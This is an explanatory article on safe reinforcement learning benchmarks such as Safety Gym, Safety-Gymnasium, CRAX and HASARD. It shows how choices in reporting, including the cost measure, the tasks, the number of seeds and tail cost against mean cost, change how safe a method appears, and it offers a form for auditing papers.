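# How reporting choices change how safe a safe reinforcement learning method appears

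## What a safe RL benchmark measures

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software agents by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, usually simulated, collects a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) adds a second number, the cost, which counts harm. The agent must keep the cost within a limit while it maximises reward. Researchers develop safe RL for uses such as robots, vehicles and power grids, where an agent that learns by making mistakes can break things or hurt people.

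To compare safe reinforcement learning methods, researchers run them on a benchmark suite, a shared set of simulated tasks, and report the scores in a table. They choose which measure of harm to report, which tasks to include, how long to train and how to average the results. These choices can make the same method look safer or less safe.

### The constrained problem

The usual mathematical form of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Write π for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The task is then

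$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return, the average total reward the policy collects in one episode (one run of the task from start to finish). The expected episode cost, $J_c(\pi)$, is the average total cost in one episode. A human picks the cost limit $d$.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave two reasons against the simpler approach of subtracting a weighted cost from the reward and training as usual. First, nobody can work out before training which penalty weight will produce the level of safety they want. Too small a penalty yields an unsafe agent, and too large a penalty may yield an agent that learns nothing. Second, a fixed weight doesn't keep the agent within the limit while it is still learning. They added that safety requirements tend to have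 a saturation point, marked by the limit $d$, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer.

$J_c$ is an average, so a policy can meet the limit with many harmless episodes and a few very harmful ones. *SteinGate* (2026) addresses this problem.

### One task, PointGoal1

One example of a benchmark task is PointGoal1, from Safety Gym, the suite Ray and colleagues released with their paper. The robot, Point, moves on a flat plane with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. It has to reach a circle on the floor, called the goal. Each time it arrives, the goal moves to a new random place, until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

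Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, the documentation page for the task's successor version, lists eight hazards and one vase. The hazards are circular patches that the robot can drive through but should not. At each step the robot earns

$$r_t = (D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{now}})\,\beta$$

where $D$ is its distance from the goal and β a constant, so it gains by approaching and loses by moving away. Reaching the goal earns a bonus. The simulator rearranges everything at the start of each episode, which stops the robot from memorising a route.

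Each step inside a hazard has a cost of 1. With the common limit of $d = 25$, a robot that spends an average of 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards counts as safe. "Safe" covers only the events to which the designers assigned a cost. Hitting the vase has no cost here, but it has one in the harder PointGoal2.

In PointGoal1, a robot earns the highest return by driving straight to the goals, because steering around the hazards takes steps it could have spent reaching goals. On this task, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, trained an agent that ignored cost. It achieved a return of 26.32 with an episode cost of 48.20, nearly twice the limit. Without this conflict between return and cost, we could learn nothing about safe RL from the task.

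### The methods that recur

Eight methods turn up again and again in results tables.

- TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) ignores cost. It improves the policy in steps small enough for its estimates to stay reliable.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also ignores cost, and limits its steps by a simpler device, usually clipping.
- PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a penalty on cost, whose weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is below.
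- TRPO-Lagrangian adds the same adjustable penalty to TRPO.
- PID-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty with a controller of the kind that engineers use in thermostats and cruise control.
- CPO (constrained policy optimisation) is a version of TRPO that computes the penalty from scratch at every update, aiming to stay close to the limit throughout training.
- FOCOPS (first order constrained optimisation in policy space) solves for the best small update that respects the limit, then projects the answer back onto policies that the neural network can represent.
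- P3O (penalised proximal policy optimisation) progressively raises a penalty coefficient when the agent breaks the limit, without a separate learning rule for a multiplier, as Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, describe it.

The Lagrangian methods need a little more explanation, because their behaviour during training affects what a table can show. They maximise

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

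and update the multiplier λ in proportion to $J_c(\pi) - d$, never letting it go below zero. The multiplier is in effect a running total of past violations. While cost is above the limit λ keeps growing, and it only starts to shrink once cost has dropped below. By then the penalty is large and the agent has become very cautious. λ drifts down, the agent grows bolder, and cost climbs past the limit again.

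*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) showed this cycle in a training run where cost and the multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle out of step. Control engineers know the pattern from controllers that react only to accumulated error. PID-Lagrangian damps the oscillations by adding a term for the current violation and another for how fast cost is changing. With plain PPO-Lagrangian, a researcher who measures the agent at the end of training may do so when cost is at a peak or a trough.

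The 2017 paper that introduced CPO reported that it held the limit better than a Lagrangian method did. In 2019, Ray and colleagues found the reverse on Safety Gym. Approximation errors kept CPO above the limit on virtually every task, while the Lagrangian methods more or less held it. Joshua Achiam was an author of both papers. The 2019 paper attributed the difference to harder tasks. If that is right, CPO appeared safe in 2017 partly because the tasks were easier.

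### Safety Gym's protocol

Before Safety Gym the field had no agreed way of scoring a safe RL method. Some researchers compared learning curves by eye and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted every unsafe event over the whole of training. Ray and colleagues proposed three measures:

- the final return, which is the average return of the policy at the end of training;
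- the final episode cost, which is the average episode cost of that same policy;
- the cost rate, which is all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps.

They paired the measures with rules for ranking agents. An agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that meets it, whatever its return. Among agents that meet the limit after the same amount of training, one ranks above another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and does at least as well on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, neither ranks above the other. Because of the saturation point, final episode cost doesn't affect the ranking once both agents are within the limit, so costs of 5 and 24 count the same.

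The PointGoal1 scores that Ji and colleagues published for six of the eight methods show how the rules work, with $d = 25$:

| Method | Final return | Final episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.32 | 48.20 |
| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.99 | 22.87 |
| FOCOPS | 14.77 | 32.95 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.46 | 37.62 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 8.15 | 26.31 |

Only TRPO-Lagrangian meets the limit, so it ranks above the other five methods. CPO earned more reward but exceeded the limit by about 2.5 steps per thousand, while PPO exceeded it by 23. The rules do not rank CPO and PPO against each other, which leaves authors a lot of discretion on tasks where most methods exceed the limit.

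The rules can also favour an agent that does nothing useful. On PointButton1, where the robot has to press a series of buttons, PID-Lagrangian had a return of −0.12 and a cost of 20.88, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 7.13 and a cost of 32.31. PID-Lagrangian ranks higher because only its cost is under the limit of 25, even though its robot accomplished nothing. This seems right to me if the limit is a real safety requirement, since an agent that breaks it is not a candidate for use. The case is weaker when the limit is a convention, as 25 mostly is.

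When two agents both meet the cost limit, their ranking depends on the cost rate, which measures how much harm each did while learning. PCPO, a variant of CPO, also met the limit on PointGoal1, with a return of 18.79 and a cost of 20.48. TRPO-Lagrangian's return is 0.20 higher, but Ji and colleagues' results tables contain no cost rates, so we can't tell from them which method is better.

Ray and colleagues expected the cost rate to be the controversial part of their protocol, so they argued for it in detail. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike total cost, it allows a rough comparison between training runs of different lengths. It includes all cost, while some alternatives include only the excess over the limit. They thought including all cost was right because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. The cost rate is also easy to compare with the limit. With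 episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of $d = 25$, the average training episode was safe if the cost rate is at most 25/1,000, or 0.025.

They admitted that the cost rate has two weaknesses. First, a much longer run can average away bad behaviour early in training. Suppose an agent incurs 100 units of cost per episode for its first million steps and 20 per episode after that. Its cost rate is 0.028 after 10 million steps, which is above the limit, and 0.024 after 20 million, which is below it, although the early harm is unchanged. Second, an agent whose episode cost swings between 0 and 50 can have the same cost rate as one that stays at 25, although the steady agent is clearly preferable.

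The cost rate matters more when an agent learns in the real world, where every unsafe step does damage. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move there from simulators. When an agent trains in simulation and only the finished policy is deployed, the final episode cost matters far more than the cost rate.

### From Safety Gym to CRAX

Safety Gym combined three robots (Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo), three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards into 18 constrained tasks. It relied on connecting software called mujoco-py, which its developers stopped updating after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite as Safety-Gymnasium. They added robots, as well as tasks with speed limits, several agents or camera input, and published a library of 16 algorithms. They also adjusted the Point and Car robots to stop them from shaking,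 so PointGoal1 scores from 2019 and 2023 come from slightly different robots.

Another suite, DSRL, covers offline learning, in which the agent learns only from recorded episodes and never acts during training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assembled recordings for 38 tasks from three simulators. Because the agent incurs no new cost during training, there is no cost rate to measure. The paper reports the trained policy's cost divided by the cost limit, so a value above 1 means the policy exceeded the limit, and averages the results over three limits.

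*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) uses first-person images from the video game Doom. It has six environments at three levels of difficulty, with episodes of up to 2,100 steps and a separate cost budget for each environment. Its costs reflect severity, so a longer fall has a higher cost.

CRAX, from 2026, has eight tasks at three levels and runs entirely on a graphics processor. On the tasks its developers timed, it ran at 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues kept the cost limit of 25, but in some tasks cost grows as the agent moves further into a hazard, so a cost of 25 doesn't necessarily mean 25 unsafe steps.

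The older suites are still in use. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses Safety-Gymnasium, and its baselines include all six of the constrained methods listed above. All of these suites keep the separate cost signal and the limit from 2019, but the cost rate has become less prominent. The main results for Safety-Gymnasium, HASARD and CRAX report return and cost at the end of training, and CRAX's figures on violations during training are in an appendix.

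### The choices behind a results table

Anyone who writes a results table has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. Which safety measure to report, and what cost limit to set.
2. Which tasks to average over, and which to leave out.
3. How much tuning each method gets, and whether its settings may change from task to task.
4. How long to train. Point robots had 10 million steps in Safety Gym, and agents in CRAX had 500 million.
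5. How many seeds (independent training runs) and evaluation episodes to use. Safety Gym's results rest on three seeds, HASARD's on five and most of CRAX's on ten.
6. Which agent's scores serve as the reference when tasks have different scales.
7. How to combine the tasks into one figure, and what to claim on the strength of it.

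## Extracting the evaluation choices from a paper

In their results table, Ji and colleagues report an episode cost of 37.62 for PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, above the limit of 25. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, ran PPO-Lagrangian on the same task with the same limit and got 19.7. So the method looks unsafe on this task in one paper and safe in the other. Ji and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, while Latyshev and colleagues trained for 5 million. There may be other differences, but Latyshev and colleagues don't state the number of seeds or the baseline's settings, so we can't tell what caused the gap.

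An audit starts with recording what the authors did, using the same form for every paper. It is better to fill in one form per claim than one per paper, because a single paper often contains several experiments run under different rules. Each form should identify the claim being tested, which is also the first item on the checklist for reporting experiments in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

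For example, in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained with five seeds on Safety-Gymnasium and reported scores after 1 million steps. In a separate study of simulated walking, they used three seeds and reported each method at the point in training where its gait best matched human gait on average. For the most complex body model, this was after 21 million steps for their own method and 90 million for the comparison method. Using one form for the whole paper would mix up these two protocols.

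### The form

| Field | What to write down | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measure and limit | The quantity that decides whether an agent is safe, and the limit for each method | Experimental setup, hyperparameter tables |
| Tasks | Number used out of the number available, with robots and levels | Headings of the results table |
| Reason for the choice of tasks | The authors' reason for including or excluding tasks | Experimental setup, task appendix |
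| Settings across tasks | Same for all tasks, or a list of those that change | Appendix tables |
| Baseline tuning | Who chose the baselines' settings, and how | Baseline appendix, footnotes |
| Training steps | Environment steps for each method on each task | Appendix tables, axes of learning curves |
| Seeds | Independent runs behind the headline result | Captions, reproducibility checklist |
| Evaluation episodes | Episodes per run behind the headline result | Evaluation appendix, captions |
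| Checkpoint | Policy at the end of training, or a selected one and the rule for selecting it | Captions, evaluation appendix |
| Reference for normalisation | The agent or value that sets the scale | Definitions of metrics |
| Aggregate | Type of average, and what it runs over | Caption of the summary figure |

Some of these fields are harder to fill in than they look.

**Tasks.** The task count should come from the results table, because the text may not match it. The setup section of *SB-TRPO* lists eight tasks, made up of three navigation tasks for each of the Point and Car robots and two tasks with speed limits. Its main table has only seven, omitting Point Circle without explanation. An appendix includes Point Button, which is not on the list.

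The level of difficulty matters too, and authors sometimes omit it. Milosevic and colleagues call one of their tasks just "PointGoal", but their table gives the best earlier result on it as a return of 19.0 with a cost of 22.9. Those are the rounded scores that Ji and colleagues report for TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, so the task is almost certainly level 1.

**Training steps.** Two methods can take the same number of steps in the environment but do very different amounts of learning. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, gave every method the same number of steps on a given task. But in their timing test on PointGoal1, the ALGD baseline made 40 times as many learning updates per step as their own method, because they kept each method's default. The form should record updates per step when a paper reports them.

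**Seeds.** The entry is the number of seeds used for the headline result. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends its evaluation from three seeds to six in an appendix, so the entry for its main results is three, with a note about the six. Some papers use different numbers for different experiments. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses three, five or ten seeds for its driving tasks, depending on their difficulty, and two for one control experiment with PPO-Lagrangian.

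**Evaluation episodes.** For Simsir and colleagues, the correct entry is the last ten points logged during training, when the agent was still exploring, because their main comparison of return and cost averages those points. They also ran 20 evaluation episodes at regular intervals with the randomness in the agent's actions switched off, but the main comparison does not use them. The auditor should also note whether the agent could have encountered the evaluation scenarios in training. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports that its 50 evaluation episodes per run in a driving simulator come from the same pool of scenarios as the training episodes.

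**Aggregate.** "Average safety" is too vague an entry because results can be averaged in more than one way. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the share of episodes without a violation in two ways. For one baseline, 1.8 per cent of all episodes were safe, but the interquartile mean over seeds was 0.0 per cent.

### Footnotes, appendices and code

The main text usually gives the cost limit and the task names. Readers need the appendices to fill in most of the other entries, and the code to fill in some.

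Appendix tables of hyperparameters are the best place to find differences in how a paper treats the methods it compares. *SB-TRPO* reports taking most of its settings from TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, but its appendix table shows some exceptions. The new method gets 50 iterations of the routine that computes each update's direction, while the other two get 15. This may make little difference to the results, but a reader of the main text would not know about it.

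Footnotes can show that a baseline does not exactly match the method it is named after. For example, Simsir and colleagues state in a footnote that the released code for ALGD contains an extra training term that the ALGD paper does not describe. When they removed the term, the method failed to learn anything useful, so they ran the released version. The entry under "baseline tuning" should be "released code, differs from paper".

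If the authors publish code, the command that launches the experiments is often the quickest source. The appendix of *SB-TRPO* includes one that sets 20 million training steps, five seeds and a cost limit of 0, and these match the text. But the command lists only two tasks, so readers can't tell from it why Point Circle is missing. Default values in configuration files are weaker evidence, since the authors may have overridden them.

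### When a fact is missing

A blank cell is ambiguous, so the auditor should use one of these entries instead:

- "None" means that the authors did not do the thing. A paper that reports raw scores has no reference for normalisation.
- "None found" means that the auditor looked in the text, captions and appendices and did not find the fact.
- "Not checked" means that the auditor has not looked everywhere the fact could be.
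- "Conflict" means that two places disagree. Both values go into the form.

Filling a gap with a customary value, such as a limit of 25 or five seeds, would hide the omissions the audit is meant to find. Inferring the missing number from other parts of the paper is also risky. Latyshev and colleagues, for example, print a ± after every score without explaining it. It could be the spread over seeds or over evaluation episodes, so it doesn't establish that they trained each method more than once.

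An auditor can write to the authors, but should record that any answer came from them and not from the paper. Preprints change between versions, so the form should also include the version's date.

### Five recent papers

The next table applies the form to five papers from 2025 and 2026, each of which proposes a new method:

- *SB-TRPO* modifies TRPO so that each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available.
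- Milosevic and colleagues reduce the credit an agent gets for present and future reward whenever it violates a constraint.
- Simsir and colleagues train a policy that generates actions by gradually removing noise, and penalise it for entering states from which a violation is likely soon.
- Latyshev and colleagues plan ahead with a learned model of the environment.
- *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* corrects each action so that a safe fallback always remains available.

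These were the first five papers on a hand-made reading list. They are not a random sample, and four of them use the same suite.

The number of tasks available in that suite, Safety-Gymnasium, depends on what one counts. Its five robots, four navigation tasks and two levels per task that carry a cost make 40 combinations. Six tasks with speed limits bring the total to 46, excluding tasks with camera input or several agents.

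| Field | *SB-TRPO* | Milosevic and colleagues | Simsir and colleagues | Latyshev and colleagues | *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measure | Share of episodes with zero cost; episode cost | Episode cost | Episode cost | Episode cost; cost rate | Share of episodes with no violation; worst violation |
| Limit | 0 | 25 | 25; one baseline 0 | Own method near 0; baselines 2 or 25 | No violations |
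| Tasks | 7 of 46 | 8 of 46 | 10 of 46 | 7 of 46 | 2 custom tasks |
| Reason for choice | For the level only | None found | None found | None found | Yes |
| Settings across tasks | Same | Same | Five change | None found | Not checked |
| Baseline tuning | Library defaults | Settings from earlier papers | Settings from earlier papers, some retuned | None found | Not checked |
| Training steps | 20M | 1M | 1M or 3M, by task | 5M | Not checked |
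| Seeds | 5 | 5 | 6 | None found | 10 |
| Evaluation episodes | Last 50 in training | None found | Last ten logged points in training | None found | 1,000 per seed |
| Checkpoint | End of training | End of training | End of training | End of training | Not checked |
| Reference for normalisation | None | None found | None | None | None |
| Aggregate | None across tasks | IQM over tasks and seeds | None across tasks | None across tasks | IQM over seeds, per task |

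The entries for Milosevic and colleagues describe their main Safety-Gymnasium comparison. The researchers also trained their own two methods, but not the baselines, for 3 million steps on the two hardest tasks.

Four of the five papers state the number of seeds, and two of those four used five seeds. In other recent work, Tomilin and colleagues trained every baseline with 20 seeds on the easiest level of CRAX's eight tasks.

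Only *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* fully explains its choice of tasks. The first task, keeping a simple vehicle in its lane, has few enough dimensions to plot where the agent can recover. The second, a looping manoeuvre with a quadrotor drone, tests whether the method scales. *SB-TRPO* explains that it uses level 2 of the navigation tasks because that level has the most hazards, but it doesn't explain why it uses those particular tasks.

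One paper, by Simsir and colleagues, changes its method's settings from task to task. Two papers keep them the same, and the table doesn't show whether the other two change them. This count depends on what each paper discloses. Simsir and colleagues have the most detailed appendix of the four papers that use Safety-Gymnasium, and we know about the five changing settings because they printed a table of them. We can't tell whether Latyshev and colleagues did the same. An auditor who marked papers down for each questionable choice would reward authors who disclose less. "None found" should therefore count as a problem too, and I would usually treat it as worse than a disclosed choice.

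The evaluation row surprised me most. Only one of the five papers clearly bases its headline safety figures on a stated number of separate evaluation episodes. Two use episodes from the end of training, and the other two don't give the number of episodes.

### How far a hand sample goes

The five papers show that some recent comparisons omit the number of seeds and that training length on the same task varies widely. On PointGoal1, Milosevic and colleagues trained for 1 million steps, Simsir and colleagues for 3 million, and Latyshev and colleagues for 5 million. Copying a baseline's score from one of these papers into another would therefore be a mistake.

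The sample can't show how common these reporting choices are. One of the five papers fully explained its tasks. Even if the five had been drawn at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share in the whole field would run from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent. The table also doesn't record why authors made their choices, or whether different choices would have changed their conclusions.

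A systematic survey could estimate the shares properly by drawing papers at random from a defined set, such as several years of the main conferences, and having two people fill in each form independently. One search found no such survey in safe RL, though one may exist.

Even a complete form records only what the authors reported, which may differ from what their code did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists several bugs that can be mistaken for experimental findings. In one that is especially relevant to safe RL, code that rescales rewards during training may accidentally rescale the costs as well. The agent would then train against a different limit from the one in the paper, and only someone who read or reran the code would notice.

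## Choosing the safety measure and the cost limit

Suppose a researcher runs a finished policy for 100 episodes. In 90 of them it incurs no cost, and in each of the other ten it incurs a cost of 100. The mean episode cost is

$$\frac{90 \times 0 + 10 \times 100}{100} = 10$$

which is well within a limit of 25. But the ten worst episodes have an average cost of 100, four times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use this example to show that a policy can meet the usual standard and still do serious harm in one episode out of ten.

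A second policy incurs a cost of 20 in every episode. Its mean cost is twice that of the first policy, but its cost over the worst ten episodes is only a fifth as high. If a paper reports only one of these measures, that choice determines which policy looks safer.

### Five measures

| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final episode cost | How much harm does the finished policy do in an average episode? | How the harm is spread over episodes |
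| Cost rate | How much harm did the agent do per step while learning? | How the finished policy behaves |
| Share of episodes within the limit | How often does the finished policy stay within the limit? | How far the other episodes exceed it |
| Tail cost | How bad are the worst 10 per cent of episodes? | How the policy behaves the rest of the time |
| Longest unsafe streak (EMCC) | How long did violations last during training? | How many separate violations there were |

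The cost rate has the further weakness that a long training run dilutes early harm.

Tail cost is a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that finance also uses. Sort the costs of 100 episodes from the lowest, $C_{(1)}$, to the highest, $C_{(100)}$. Tail cost is then the average of the last ten:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)}$$

The tail cost can't be lower than the mean cost, so a policy whose tail cost is within the limit also meets the limit on average. Because costs are never negative, the tail cost also can't be more than ten times the mean. A policy that just meets a mean limit of 25 could therefore have a tail cost as high as 250.

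Authors also choose how much of the tail to average. Some report the average cost over the worst half or the worst quarter of episodes. For the policy in the opening example, the average is 20 over the worst half, 40 over the worst quarter and 100 over the worst tenth. With a limit of 25, the policy passes only when the worst half is used.

The share of episodes within the limit is easy to understand, but it can improve while the tail cost gets worse. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and trained one agent for each version. With one hazard, 90 per cent of episodes were within the limit and the tail cost was 40.9. With two hazards, the share rose to 94 per cent and the tail cost rose to 116.2. The six episodes out of 100 that exceeded the limit must therefore have had an average cost of at least 177. These are single runs, so they are weak evidence about the effect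 of hazards, but they show that the two measures can rank agents in opposite orders.

*Saute RL* (2022) reports both the mean cost and the level that 99 per cent of episodes stayed below. On the Car Goal task, PID-Lagrangian had a lower mean cost than CPO (13.72 against 16.75) but a higher 99 per cent level (83 against 73).

### The longest unsafe streak

Ten separate unsafe steps have the same total cost as ten in a row. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argued that the long violation is more harmful, and proposed a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They calculated it as follows:

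1. For each training episode, find the longest run of consecutive steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values among the episodes that the agent collects between two policy updates.
3. Split training into thirds. Within each third, average the highest 10 per cent of the values from step 2.

They tested EMCC on Circle2D, a small task they designed, in which the agent tries to get close to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden region. Episodes last 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11. But in the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, which means streaks of about 10 and 25 unsafe steps. Although WCSAC explored more dangerously, its finished policy was safer, with a mean cost of 0.01 compared with 8.28 for CPO, which is over the limit.

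Another of their comparisons is less convincing. On PointCircle1, from Safety-Gymnasium, TRPO-Lagrangian had a final mean cost of 74.73. SAC-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty to the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, had 182.4. EMCC in the last third of training reversed the order, with 0.58 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.21 for SAC-Lagrangian. However, TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes between updates and SAC-Lagrangian collected one. The highest of 20 values will usually be higher than a single value, so step 2 puts TRPO-Lagrangian at a disadvantage. The Circle2D result doesn't have this problem, because CPO had the lower EMCC despite collecting ten times as many episodes per update as WCSAC.

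An agent with a low EMCC isn't necessarily safe, either. On three levels of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden region. It crossed in about nine steps, so its EMCC was low, but its cost was well above the limit of 5.

EMCC is more useful when episodes can end early. In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot has to move forward without going too fast, and the episode stops if it falls. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower episode cost than SAC-LB, another variant of SAC, but its episodes were much shorter. Because EMCC divides by episode length, TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC was higher (0.85 against 0.76). An agent that keeps falling has little time to incur cost, so Eckel and colleagues also plotted episode length for this task. All their results are averages over three seeds.

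### Safe on average, unsafe in the tail

In a study published in October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They trained each agent for 1 million steps, then ran each final policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout every time and the randomness in its actions switched off.

| Method | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost | Tail cost ÷ limit |
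|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
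| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |

Every tail cost is far above the limit, but only CPO on PointGoal1 is safe on average, with a mean cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139. The other eight entries also exceed the limit on average, so an ordinary results table would already have shown that they are unsafe.

The number of runs is small, and the highest ratio, 18.2, comes from a single run. Short training may also have made the methods look worse. TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 47 on PointGoal1 here, but 22.87 in Ji and colleagues' results after 10 million steps. The table is good evidence that tail costs can be several times the mean, but weaker evidence about how large they are in fully trained policies.

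Tetteh and Fleming also tried to bring the tail cost down without losing the return. They made 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, using four approaches:

- predicting which states can still avoid a violation, and putting safety first in the others;
- telling the agent how much of its cost limit remains in the current episode;
- setting the multiplier from the tail of recent episode costs instead of the mean;
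- predicting the whole distribution of future costs for each action, and penalising its upper end.

All four approaches failed. As the constraints became stronger, the return fell towards zero, while the tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130. The second approach had worked in *Saute RL*, where at least 99 per cent of Car Goal episodes had no cost and the agent lost little return. But that task was much easier, since even an agent that ignored cost had a mean cost of only 19.88. The failure may therefore be specific to tasks with dense hazards.

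The results differed for locomotion, where a robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed threshold. The next table gives tail costs for eight tasks. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's variant of SAC, predicts the distribution of costs and explores optimistically.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | 0 | 597 | 581 |
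| Hopper (locomotion) | 1.0 | 97 | 18 |
| Ant (locomotion) | 0.9 | 6.1 | 15 |
| Walker2d (locomotion) | 10.7 | 6.8 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 358 | 475 | 297 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 397 | 245 | 242 |
| CarButton1 (navigation) | 468 | 331 | 419 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | 204 | 76 | 396 |

On every locomotion task, at least one method has a tail cost within the limit, but no method does on any navigation task. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20, and nearly all of that cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

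Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that the tail cost can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. On HalfCheetah, every OQ-SAC episode they examined was within the cost limit, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7 per cent were within the limit. They acknowledge that other differences between running and navigating could also explain the results. Most of these results come from three seeds, and each tail cost is estimated from only ten episodes per run, which makes it less precise than the mean.

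### The case for mean cost

Most constrained methods are designed to control only the mean cost. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a safe RL library, and *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* both describe PPO-Lagrangian as adjusting its multiplier using only the gap between mean episode cost and the limit. The policy with ten episodes at cost 100 and a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode would produce the same multiplier update. Mean cost is therefore the right test of whether such a method solves the problem its designers set, and a high tail cost doesn't show that it has failed to do so.

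The mean is also the right measure for harms that add up, such as wear on a machine, because the total harm is the mean multiplied by the number of episodes. Reporting the mean also allows comparison with earlier papers, because nearly all of them report it.

These are good reasons to keep reporting mean cost, but they don't justify calling a policy safe for uses in which a single bad episode is unacceptable. For those uses, authors also need to report tail cost, especially if they designed the method to control it. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the benchmark tables for SL-SAC, a 2026 method that adjusts its multiplier using tail cost, show mean cost.

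A method built to control the mean cost may even control the tail if it is trained to a stricter limit than the one used for evaluation. When Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian to a limit of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, its tail cost was 0 on both. PPO-Lagrangian controlled the tail on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah. The study used only one seed for each limit. An audit should record the training limit and the evaluation limit separately, since a method can look safer just because it was trained to a stricter limit.

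### Agents that do nothing

Often, the easiest way for an agent to keep its cost low is to stand still. HASARD, the suite based on Doom, has a version with a cost limit of 0, in which a violation ends the episode or wipes out much of the agent's progress. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian agents in this version learned to keep choosing the action that does nothing. In Armament Burden, where the agent must collect and deliver weapons, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 0.00 and a return of 0.01, while PPO, which ignores cost, had a return of 13.97.

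PPO-Lagrangian's low cost here is no evidence that it can learn to do a task safely, because a program that never moved would have had an equally low cost. If only costs were reported, the method would look perfect. Returns are also needed to tell whether a low cost came from learning the task. It did in Precipice Plunge, where the agent climbs down into a cave. PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 0.65 and a return of 194.4 there, compared with a return of 38.4 for PPO, whose episodes ended at the first bad fall.

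Standing still isn't always safe, either, because a robot that stops inside a hazard in PointGoal1 incurs a cost at every remaining step. The agent that Tetteh and Fleming trained with two hazards was neither useful nor safe, with a return of −0.4 and a tail cost of 116.2.

For these reasons, they compare tail costs only between policies with similar returns on the same task. They don't define "similar" numerically, because reward scales differ so much between tasks. Without a comparison like this, a method can appear safer just because it does less of the task.

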